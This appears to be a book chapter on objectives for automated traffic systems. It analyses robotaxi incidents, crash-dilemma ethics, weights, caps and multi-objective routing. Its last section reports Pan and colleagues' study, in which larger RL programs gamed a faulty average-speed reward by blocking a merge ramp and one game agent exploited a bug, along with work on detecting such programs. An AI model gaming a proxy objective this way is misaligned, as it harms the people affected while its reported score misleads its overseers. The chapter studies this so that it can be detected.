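On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

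Cruise had included a rule for this situation. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred, according to the recall notice Cruise filed with the NHTSA, the US car safety regulator. Fortune (2023) quotes Cruise's explanation that the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", so the immediate failure was in perception.

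The plan also didn't allow for a wrong diagnosis. The car had been tracking the woman, and its camera had recorded the other car hitting her, but it then lost track of her. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, but they connected only when it was already pulling over. The car stopped because the woman's trapped body caused wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

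This manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Reaching the roadside was a proxy for safety that failed when someone was under the car.

The case for a missing rule is stronger a few seconds earlier, when the woman walked across the robotaxi's lane in a crosswalk before the other driver hit her. During the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the robotaxi accelerated by 8 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone when it arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect them, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. A program that checks only for a predicted collision leaves out the extra caution that the law requires. The NHTSA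 investigated Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians after two reports of crashes and two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Anyone who wants to learn from such a case depends on what the company discloses. Cruise's leaders accepted that they had not explained the dragging in their first meetings with officials, according to a law firm's report that the company filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). They had relied on a video, but internet problems may have prevented some officials from seeing all of it. A council should require the original recordings after any serious incident.

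### School buses

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a case in Atlanta that September. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop signs. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

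This car was clearly designed to follow the rule, since it stopped and sent the relevant question. A person then gave the wrong answer, and the design allowed that one answer to override what the car's own cameras could see. A constraint that one person can remove by mistake gives less protection than it appears to. But if the constraint were absolute, a car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one could block the road indefinitely. Waymo could instead require a second opinion whenever an answer conflicts with the car's sensors.

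The other cases may have different causes, which the NTSB has not yet determined. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the defect behind the recall could make a car pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping. That suggests the car had the rule but failed to apply it, or stopped applying it. On 9 November 2026 the NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

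None of the roughly two dozen Austin incidents known by January involved a collision. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says he is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, and the five other vehicles in Austin reflect poorly on human drivers. Even so, parents rely on every driver stopping, and an objective that counted only injuries would have recorded no harm in these cases.

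### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm the decision. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross with less delay.

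As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars will be waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes. The same check would cause hardly any delay if only 50 requests arrived each minute.

The mistake was a scope error. The cars had a rule for dark signals, and Waymo's account does not suggest that they failed to see the signals. But the confirmation rule, which made sense for one cautious car, left out the effect of hundreds stopping together. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. Each request delayed other road users as well as the car that sent it, much as each driver on Pigou's short road slows everyone already there.

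### Whose life to protect

None of these cars had to choose between two people's lives. If one did, and its objective was to maximise QALYs, it would usually protect the younger person, who has more years to lose. In the earlier example, the 40-year-old would lose 34 QALYs by dying and the 80-year-old would lose 5.6, so the car would accept a 60 per cent chance of killing the older person to avoid a 10 per cent chance of killing the younger one. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, which narrows the gap, but even if the impact were three times as likely to kill the 80-year-old, the expected QALY loss from hitting her would be only half that from hitting the 40-year-old.

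Many people seem to agree with the direction of this rule. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In a 2018 *Nature* paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

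But the survey is poor evidence for what a car should do. The participants chose to take part and did not represent their countries' populations. They also tended to spare people of high social status, a preference few engineers would want to build into a car. The survey also told people each character's age and made them choose whom to spare. In 2020, when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the further option of treating everyone equally, most preferred it.

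A German government commission had already rejected such distinctions in its 20 rules for automated driving, published in 2017. The rules prohibit any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Germany included a similar ban in its road traffic law in 2021. Maximising total QALYs would break the commission's rule because the total depends on both age and health. Using equal value life years instead would remove the difference in health but still favour the young. The commission did accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, so a car could consider how many people would be hurt but not how many years they had left to live.

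A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its results, can object that equal treatment saves fewer QALYs. In 100 crashes where a car must hit one of the two people in the example, always sparing the younger one would save 1,420 more QALYs than tossing a coin. The earlier defence of age-based rules also applies, since everyone who reaches 80 was once 40.

Supporters of equal treatment can reply that a hospital with one bed for two patients has to turn away someone who needs its help, whereas a pedestrian only needs the car not to hit her, and her claim not to be hit does not weaken as she ages. Because the car creates the danger, the case for ignoring age is stronger for a car than for a hospital. The consequentialist's figure of 1,420 QALYs also depends on the car estimating ages correctly in a fraction of a second, and on crashes that offer such a choice being common enough to add up.

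The city's routing system would raise the same issue without identifying anyone. If it sent dangerous traffic past a care home to keep that traffic away from a school, it would be using the ages of the people on each street. The German rule covers unavoidable accidents, so it doesn't settle this case. Children may also be more likely to run into the road, which would be a reason to protect the school regardless of how many years anyone has left.

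### Spreading risk between road users

A car can affect people's safety long before a crash becomes unavoidable. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that accounts for these smaller risks. For each path the car could take, it multiplies the estimated probability of a collision with each road user by the likely harm. It then compares the paths by four principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, and take account of who is responsible for the danger. A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk.

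An invented example shows why one principle is not enough. A car wants to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. The numbers are units of expected harm:

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Largest risk | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Pass wide and fast | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

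Passing close has the lowest total risk but puts all of it on the cyclist. A planner that considered only equality would pass wide and fast, although that is worse for everyone than simply passing wide. A planner that gave equal weight to the total risk and the largest individual risk would pass wide, because the two add up to 10 for that option, compared with 12 for passing close and 16 for passing wide and fast. A limit of five units of risk for any one person would also rule out passing close.

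Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It put less risk on other road users, and more on the car's occupants, than a version that considered only the occupants' risk. This is evidence that engineers can turn such principles into a working program, but not that they have found the right weights. The result also depends on the planner's risk estimates, which can be wrong, as when the Uber car in Tempe estimated for several seconds that the woman was not in its path.

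Buyers may resist a car that puts them at more risk to protect strangers. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. A council that wants risk shared fairly would have to require every operator to share it, since a company that did so voluntarily might lose customers to one that didn't.

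### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Some researchers think crash dilemmas get too much attention. These dilemmas are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the ethics of self-driving cars should start from ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Julian De Freitas and colleagues have added that real dilemmas are rare, and that a car is unlikely to both recognise one and have enough control to act on its choice.

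Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that a thought experiment does not have to be realistic to be useful. A dilemma removes the complications of real traffic so that people can see which values conflict, and the same values may conflict in ordinary driving. The overtaking example supports him, since choosing between a close and a wide pass partly means choosing who should bear the risk.

But the investigations support Himmelreich on where engineers should spend their time. A rule about whom to sacrifice would have changed nothing in Tempe, where the software did not recognise a person, or in San Francisco, where Cruise's car misclassified the collision. Better rules for slowing down near people, and for stopping when the software's confidence is low, might have helped in both cases.

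Ordinary decisions also matter more because a fleet repeats them so often. If a fleet passes close to cyclists 100 million times a year, and each close pass adds a one-in-ten-million chance of death, about ten more cyclists will die each year. An engineer could watch thousands of those passes without seeing anything that looked like a dilemma.

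## Writing the missing values into the objective

Suppose the council asks residents of the street in the two-road case what its score omits, and they tell it about their street life. The engineers can then give street life a weight in the score, cap the traffic, rank street life above or below health, or have the program draw up several plans for people to choose from.

If *x* thousand of the 6,000 daily vehicles use the street and the rest use the motorway, the people living nearby lose

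*H*(*x*) = 10(6 − *x*) + 0.25*x* = 60 − 9.75*x*

QALYs a year. The council requires every trip to run, so with nothing else in the objective the program chooses *x* = 6.

### Giving street life a weight

A weighted objective adds the missing value to the sum:

minimise *H*(*x*) + *w* · *S*(*x*).

Here *S* is the amount of street life lost and *w* is the number of QALYs one unit of it is worth. This suits values that people will trade in small amounts, such as a minute's delay for slightly cleaner air.

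The shape of *S* matters as much as the weight. If each extra thousand vehicles does the same damage, the score is a straight line and its lowest point is at one end. That is why the program filled the street when street life was worth 0.11 QALYs a year to each resident, and emptied it at 0.12. No weight makes 1,000 vehicles the single best answer. An engineer who adjusts the weight to find a compromise will see all the traffic jump from one road to the other.

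The best plan is a compromise only if the damage grows faster than the traffic. Suppose each of the 500 residents loses 0.00975*x*² QALYs' worth of street life a year, so that doubling the traffic quadruples the damage. The score becomes 60 − 9.75*x* + 4.875*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1. If new research doubled the estimated harm from exhaust, the best plan would move to *x* = 2. That flexibility is useful if the curve is right, but these figures are invented, and a real council would have to estimate its own. A weight also gives residents no guarantee, because a large enough gain elsewhere always outweighs their loss.

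### Capping the traffic

A hard constraint does give a guarantee. With a cap of 1,000 vehicles a day, the program has to

minimise *H*(*x*) subject to *x* ≤ 1.

The best plan now loses 50.25 QALYs a year. Without the cap it would lose 1.5, so the cap adds 48.75 to the loss. The cap's *shadow price*, the improvement in the score from loosening it by one unit, is 9.75 QALYs a year for each extra 1,000 daily vehicles. Most optimisation software can report this figure along with the plan.

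The council can use the shadow price to check its own judgement. Divided among 500 residents, 9.75 QALYs is 0.0195 each, or about a week of healthy life. A council that allows 1,000 vehicles but not 2,000 is implying that the second thousand would take away street life worth at least that much to each resident every year. If the councillors find this hard to believe, they have set the cap too low.

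The program also fills the street's allowance of 1,000 vehicles every day, because every vehicle it moves there improves the score. If the council chose that number as the most that residents could put up with on a bad day, they will get that much traffic every day. The council should choose a level that people could live with permanently, and allow for error. Drivers outside the scheme will make the count vary, so a plan for exactly 1,000 may break the cap on about half of all days. Planning for 900 instead loses just under one QALY a year.

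A cap protects only what it specifies. A daily limit lets the program send all 1,000 vehicles between eight and nine in the morning, when children are walking to school. A limit on one street can also move traffic to the next. Suppose a parallel street has 600 residents and no cap, and each thousand vehicles there causes a loss of 0.3 QALYs. The program puts 1,000 vehicles on the first street and 5,000 on the second, for a total loss of 1.75 QALYs. The cap now seems to add only 0.25 QALYs to the loss, and its shadow price falls to 0.05. When the shadow price is this low, the council should check where the traffic has gone.

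Sometimes no plan meets every constraint. If the motorway closes, 6,000 trips cannot all take place with only 1,000 vehicles on the street. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) avoids hard limits on road capacity. Any number of vehicles can use a stretch of road, but the penalty per vehicle jumps when the load passes certain thresholds. The paper uses these steps to represent congestion, and a council could use them to protect a street. It might set the penalty at 5 QALYs per thousand vehicles for loads up to 1,000, and at 15 per thousand for every vehicle once the load is higher. On a normal day the program would stop at 1,000, since each thousand moved saves only 9.75 QALYs, but in an emergency the traffic could still get through.

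### Limiting each driver's detour

Traffic caps protect people beside the road. They don't stop the program from sending one driver a very long way round so that others can travel faster. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, designed a constraint for this purpose. Their method, the *constrained system optimum*, has four steps:

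1. Give every road a fixed "normal length", which can be a distance or a typical travel time.
2. For each origin and destination, find the route with the smallest normal length, *L*.
3. Choose a tolerance factor *φ*, and allow only routes whose normal length is at most *φL*.
4. Among the traffic patterns that use only those routes, find the one with the lowest total travel time.

The choice of normal length mattered. When Jahn and colleagues used travel times on empty roads in the Berlin district of Neukölln, any tolerance below 1.4 made total travel time longer than when drivers chose their own routes. They got better results with travel times at user equilibrium. The drivers' own pattern then always satisfies the limit, so the best allowed pattern cannot be worse, apart from small calculation errors.

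They tested the method on seven networks based on real cities. The table gives results for five of them with *φ* = 1.02, a limit of 2 per cent. The possible saving is the difference in total travel time between user equilibrium and the system optimum.

| Network | Share of the possible saving achieved | Extra time over the fastest driver on the same trip, for 99% of drivers | The same at the system optimum |
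|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | 94% | Up to 12% | Up to 21% |
| Chicago, simplified | 84% | Up to 12% | Up to 24% |
| Neukölln | 68% | Up to 30% | Up to 56% |
| Friedrichshain | 67% | Up to 65% | Up to 106% |
| Berlin | 61% | Up to 21% | Up to 44% |

A tight limit kept most of the benefit. In Neukölln, about 80 per cent of drivers also spent less time on the road than at user equilibrium. These are calculations for steady traffic in which every driver obeys, so a real scheme would probably achieve less.

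The table also shows that some drivers in Friedrichshain took 65 per cent longer than others making the same trip, despite the 2 per cent limit. The limit applies to normal lengths, which are fixed in advance, rather than to travel times in actual traffic. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) criticise the constraint for this reason in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* and limit the ratio of actual travel times instead.

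That limit is hard to impose directly, so they use a weight to approximate it. Their program minimises

*α* · (total travel time) + (1 − *α*) · (equilibrium sum),

where the equilibrium sum is a quantity that is lowest when traffic is at user equilibrium. On Pigou's two roads, with a share *y* of drivers on the short one, the expression becomes

60(1 − *y*) + 30(1 + *α*)*y*².

It is lowest at *y* = 1/(1 + *α*), where the slow journey takes 1 + *α* times as long as the fast one. Setting *α* to ½ gives the limit of 1.5 from the earlier example, with two thirds of drivers on the short road. Real networks have no such formula, so the planner tries many values of *α* and keeps the best result that satisfies the limit. On the networks they tested, Jalota and colleagues could halve unfairness while adding at most 2 per cent to total travel time.

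Su and colleagues used the same technique on four test networks to compare limits on worst-case unfairness with limits on average unfairness. The average limit allowed a lower total travel time in every comparison but one. This is partly because, as on Pigou's roads, a limit on the average lets some drivers exceed it.

A council could also combine a limit with taking turns. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that their rotation works with a constrained pattern as well as with the system optimum, so nobody's turn on the slow route has to be extremely long.

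### Learning under a constraint

If the program learns by trial and error, its engineers need to put the cap into the learning problem. They usually describe that problem as a *Markov decision process*, which combines the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning with the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget:

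maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

E is the average over all possible random outcomes, *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost at time *t*, and *d* is the budget. Here the reward is health, the cost is the number of vehicles on the street, and the budget is an average of 1,000 vehicles a day.

One common method subtracts a penalty, *λ*, from the program's reward for each unit of cost. The program maximises the result, and after each round the training procedure raises *λ*, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. When *λ* settles, it equals the shadow price, which on the two roads is 9.75 QALYs per thousand vehicles.

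The fine may not settle. Suppose it starts at 9 and changes by 1 for every thousand vehicles above or below the budget. On the first day the fine is less than 9.75, so the program sends all 6,000 vehicles down the street. That is 5,000 over the budget, so the fine rises to 14. The program leaves the street empty for the next five days while the fine falls back to 9, then fills it again. Traffic averages exactly 1,000 vehicles a day, and the loss of health averages 50.25 QALYs a year, the same as with the ordinary cap.

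This schedule meets the budget, but residents who had asked for a quiet street would be unlikely to accept 6,000 vehicles every sixth day. The council has to apply the limit to each day or hour, not to the average. Because unexpected events can push traffic over the cap under any plan, the council might require the count to stay under the cap on at least 99 days in 100.

### Putting values in strict order

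Under a strict priority order, the program first minimises *f*₁, then minimises *f*₂ among the plans with the lowest possible *f*₁, and so on down the list. This suits legal duties and emergencies, when the council must decide in advance which rule to relax. If the motorway closes, all 6,000 vehicles use the street if the trips rank above the street cap, and 5,000 trips do not happen if the cap ranks higher. Most councils would rank the fire crew's access above both.

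A strict order is usually too rigid for everyday choices, because two plans rarely tie on the first measure and so the lower ones hardly ever count. If health comes first and street life second, the program fills the street with traffic just as it would if street life had been left out. If street life comes first, the program would accept any loss of health to keep one more car off the street.

A tolerance makes the order less extreme. The council could let the program consider every plan within 1 QALY of the best for health, and choose the one with the least traffic on the street. This would take about 103 of the 6,000 vehicles off the street. But someone has to choose the tolerance, which raises the same question as choosing a weight.

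### Letting people choose from a set of plans

The program can also leave the weighing to people. It works out which plans are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If lower is better on each measure *f*ᵢ, a plan *p* qualifies when no plan *q* has

*f*ᵢ(*q*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*p*) for every *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*q*) < *f*ᵢ(*p*) for some *i*.

On the two roads, every split qualifies, because moving a vehicle always helps either health or street life and harms the other. The council would see that the loss is 60 QALYs a year with an empty street, 50.25 with 1,000 vehicles, 30.75 with 3,000 and 1.5 with a full street, but it would still have to choose. The method suits occasional decisions such as where to set the cap, but nobody can consult the council each time a lorry breaks down.

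The options also depend on what the program can control. Bach, Göttlich and Ulke (2026), in *Influence of Routing and Speed Limits on Optimal Solutions*, calculated the trade-off between traffic flow and air pollution on a small simulated network. Speed limits improved both more than routing did, and adding them produced plans strictly better than any that used routing alone. Before it gives up either health or street life, a council should therefore ask whether slower motorway traffic would save some of both.

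A trade-off set can omit the same values as a single score. Bach and colleagues measure efficiency by adding up the flow on every road over time. That sum equals the total distance driven, so it can rise when a vehicle takes a detour. They average pollution over the area of the map, so an empty field counts as much as a school playground of the same size. If a plan's only advantage is something that nobody measured, the program will discard it as inferior before the council sees it.

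### Who bears the loss

To make the objective reflect how losses are shared out, the city can change how it adds them up. In another invented case, it has to choose one of three routes for its lorries:

| Route | Residents | Healthy years each can expect in a lifetime | QALYs each would lose in a year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Road | 200 | 60 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Park Road | 1,000 | 75 | 0.003 | 3 |
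| Ring Road | 5,000 | 68 | 0.001 | 5 |

If ℓᵢ is person *i*'s loss, the city could minimise the plain total, Σ ℓᵢ. It could use *equity weights* and minimise Σ *g*ᵢℓᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is larger for people who are already badly off. It could give strict priority to the worst off by protecting the people with the fewest healthy years first, then the next group. Or it could look only at the size of the losses, and either minimise the largest one or require ℓᵢ ≤ *m* for everyone. Suppose that the weights are 2 for Hill Road, 0.8 for Park Road and 1 for Ring Road, and that *m* is 0.005 QALYs a year, or nearly two days of healthy life:

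| Rule | Best route | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | Hill | Park | Ring |
| Smallest total with equity weights | Park | Hill | Ring |
| Strict priority to the worst off | Park | Ring | Hill |
| Smallest loss to any one person | Ring | Park | Hill |
| Limit of 0.005 each, then smallest total | Park | Ring | Not allowed |

Equity weights can change the result: Park Road scores better than Hill Road once Hill Road's weight is more than 1.5 times Park Road's. In the choice between the motorway and the street, the street's residents would need a weight more than 40 times that of the people near the motorway. Equity weights therefore give a small group little protection when many people are on the other side.

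Strict priority takes no account of how many people are affected, so it would still select Park Road if 100,000 people lived there and lost 300 QALYs a year between them. Minimising the largest individual loss can also produce a plan that few people would have proposed. In the case of the motorway and the street, it splits the traffic so that every resident near either road loses 0.0015 QALYs a year. The total loss is then 30.75 QALYs a year, and the street carries 3,000 vehicles a day.

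A limit on individual losses is easier to explain to residents, but the program will go right up to it, as it did with the traffic cap. If it can divide the lorries between routes, it sends half of them along Hill Road, where each resident loses exactly 0.005 QALYs, and the rest along Park Road. The limit also has to cover all of the city's decisions together. Ten schemes that each take 0.004 QALYs from every member of a household would each pass if judged separately, although together they would take two weeks of healthy life from each person every year.

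### Values with no common scale

Every weight sets an exchange rate between values, and a cap implies one through its shadow price. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that some choices have no such rate. She rejects the assumption that when two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose that councillors compare an empty street with one that takes 1,000 vehicles and saves 9.75 QALYs a year, and judge that neither is better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better, so raising the saving to 9.8 QALYs should persuade all the councillors to accept the traffic, but it might persuade none of them.

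Chang describes such options as *on a par*. They are very different, each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same range of value. She doesn't think ignorance explains these cases, since someone can taste two teas, know exactly how much they like each, and still find that neither is better and that they aren't equal. Nor does she think vagueness explains them. People can settle whether a vague word applies by agreeing on a definition or tossing a coin, but nobody should choose a child's foster home that way.

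She also criticises engineers who adjust weights until a sample of results looks right. How much a value matters depends on the circumstances, so weights that work in the sample may fail elsewhere. For example, Alder Street's pavement matters more when school ends than at three in the morning.

She proposes instead that the program report a hard choice and refer it to people. They can commit to one of the values, and the program then makes the smallest change to its weights that puts their option ahead and uses the new weights from then on. Or they can pick an option without ranking it higher, and the program will treat the same choice as hard next time.

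Giving each value a range of weights is one way to find the hard choices Chang mentions. If street life is worth between 0.05 and 0.2 QALYs a year to each resident, the total loss from a full street is between 26.5 and 101.5 QALYs. The motorway loses 60 QALYs, which is within that range, so the program refers the choice to the council. If street life is instead worth between 0.02 and 0.08, a full street loses at most 41.5 QALYs, and the program can use it without asking.

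A critic can reply that the traffic has to go somewhere. Any decision the council makes gives up some health for some street life, at a rate anyone can work out, and refusing to look at that rate can be wasteful. Suppose two similar streets each have a cap of 1,000 vehicles, with shadow prices of 9.75 and 1 QALY per thousand. Raising the first cap to 2,000 and reducing the second to zero would save 8.75 QALYs a year, with no more total traffic on the two streets.

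This does not refute Chang, who holds that weights should follow from decisions about particular cases, so a rate calculated afterwards need not have been the reason for the decision. But the critic is right about streets that are alike, since the council has no grounds for treating them so differently. If one street has a school and the other a market, the two rates may reflect a real difference.

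Chang's proposal is also slow, and she accepts that it may be impractical for some uses. She thinks AI is less suitable for work full of hard choices. The council can avoid ruling on each routing decision by treating the cap as the hard choice, discussing it properly once, and letting the program find routes within it.

### Who sets the weights and caps

Chang says engineers are often left to choose the weights. They can calculate the losses a cap would cause, but they aren't trained to judge how much health a quiet street is worth. The council can't leave the decision to the people affected either. The street's 500 residents might well vote for no traffic, but the 20,000 people near the motorway could outvote them and fill the street with traffic. An elected council that has heard both groups is better placed to decide, and voters can remove it if they disagree.

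The council must treat existing laws, including those on discrimination, as constraints whatever their shadow price, and it needs legal power to restrict drivers outside the scheme. In England, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 allows traffic authorities to restrict traffic on a road to preserve the amenities of the area, normally after they have published the proposal and considered objections.

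The council should publish each weight and cap with its shadow price, so residents can see the trade-offs it has made. It should also name an official who can lift a cap in an emergency, for a fixed number of hours and with a written reason. Otherwise the engineer on duty when the motorway closes will have to decide how much traffic the street can take.

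## Testing the objective in simulation and on real roads

A council can choose its weights and caps carefully and still leave something out. Engineers can look for what is missing by letting a program optimise the draft objective in a simulator, where a bad plan harms nobody, and then testing the objective on a small share of real traffic.

### The cars on the ramp

Pan and colleagues studied what happens when programs of different strength optimise the wrong traffic score. They wrote a formula for what they wanted from the traffic, called the true reward, and trained programs on faulty versions of it. Because they had both, they could see when a program did well on a faulty version but badly on the true reward.

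The simulations used two small road networks. In the merge network, cars from a ramp join a highway. In the bottleneck network, 10 to 20 cars with simulated human drivers and one to four self-driving cars travel along a road that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The program controlled only the self-driving cars, setting each one's acceleration based on its position and speed and those of the vehicles directly ahead and behind.

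The simulated humans followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of how people drive. In its usual form, a driver's acceleration is

*a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*₀/*g*)²],

where *a* is the strongest acceleration the driver uses, *v* is the current speed, *v*₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, *g* is the gap to the car in front and *g*₀ is the gap the driver wants. Suppose a driver has twice the desired gap and another car merges into the middle of it. The last term rises from ¼ to 1, and the driver brakes. Every merge therefore tends to slow the highway for a moment.

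The true reward favoured short journeys and little acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on four faulty versions, with these results:

| Faulty objective | Type of fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
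| Rewards average speed in place of journey time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Counts speed only near the merge | Scope error | Yes | Yes |

When the objective was average speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to make room, so average speed went up. Average journey time also went up, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

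An invented example shows how average speed and average travel time can both rise. Nineteen cars are on a two-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all twenty travel at 80 km/h and take 90 seconds. If it stops, the nineteen travel at 90 km/h and take 80 seconds, while the car on the ramp is still waiting when the simulation ends after ten minutes. The average speed rises from 80 to 85.5 km/h, and the average time rises from 90 to 106 seconds.

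A stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, whereas each extra minute of waiting adds to the journey time. On these figures, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever more than eight highway cars benefit. Journey time can also be misleading if the engineers average only completed trips, because that leaves out the stuck car and the average seems to fall from 90 seconds to 80.

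Pan and colleagues call an abrupt change of this kind a *phase transition*. The cars merged when the neural network was below a certain size and blocked the ramp when it was above that size. An engineer who extended the trend from smaller networks would have missed the change. A larger network can represent more ways of driving, including some that a smaller one never finds. The true reward also fell when the researchers let the program set acceleration more finely, although its score stayed about the same.

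### Objectives that did no harm

The objective that penalised acceleration too little did no harm as networks grew. One plausible reason is that a driver who keeps braking and speeding up also loses time, so an objective based mainly on journey time already favours smooth driving. The researchers also tested objectives for a pandemic, a diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Across all four settings, four of the nine faulty objectives were harmless in this sense.

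In the game Riverraid, one faulty objective rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so the two rewards rose together. But some programs found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could collect the faulty reward without playing the game.

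Whether an objective counts as harmless also depends on how engineers test it. In a test where they enlarged the network, Pan and colleagues list as harmless an Atari objective that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But when they trained a program for longer on an objective with the same fault, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

They list one of the two misweighted traffic objectives as harmless, yet they labelled most of the individual programs trained on misweighted objectives as problematic (7 of 10 on the merge network and 9 of 12 at the bottleneck). Both results can be true, because the labels are based on comparing programs with one another, while the list shows whether larger neural networks did worse. A council should therefore check both how well each program performs and whether stronger programs do worse.

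The researchers made the objectives faulty on purpose, so the experiments show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The researchers also had to choose the true reward. In the diabetes test, they assumed a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost. Larger networks reduced the medical risk but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A patient who cared more about health than money could prefer that treatment and would not call the objective faulty.

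The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found a more gradual pattern in language models trained to score well with an imperfect copy of a judge. The original judge's scores for them rose and then fell along a smooth curve, and larger models did not over-optimise noticeably more than smaller ones. A council therefore can't count on seeing a sudden jump, or assume that a small program is safe. Other researchers have since used the merge problem to develop methods that prevent the blockage.

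### Detecting bad programs from their actions

Because the city has no formula for its true reward, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify bad programs without one. They gave it a trusted program, usually a small or medium-sized one, whose results people had found acceptable. At every tenth step of a 270-step traffic simulation, the detector compared how likely the trusted program and the new one were to take each action in the same situation.

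One way to compare them is the Hellinger distance. For a choice between separate actions, such as braking or not braking, it is

½ Σᵢ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the two programs take action *i*. The distance is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never take the same action. If one brakes 10 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, it is about 0.11. The detector then combined the distances from the whole simulation into a single score, using either their mean or their range.

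The table gives the chance that a problematic program got a higher score than an acceptable one. A detector that scored programs at random would get 50 per cent.

| Objective | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 74.1% |

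The mean worked best at the bottleneck but was little better than guessing for the objective that led to the ramp blockage. The range did better on that objective but poorly on the scope error, so an engineer who didn't know what was wrong with an objective wouldn't know which detector to trust. The samples were also small. For the misweighting on the merge network, the researchers had seven problematic programs and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs. The score of 81.0 per cent means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered the score by almost five points.

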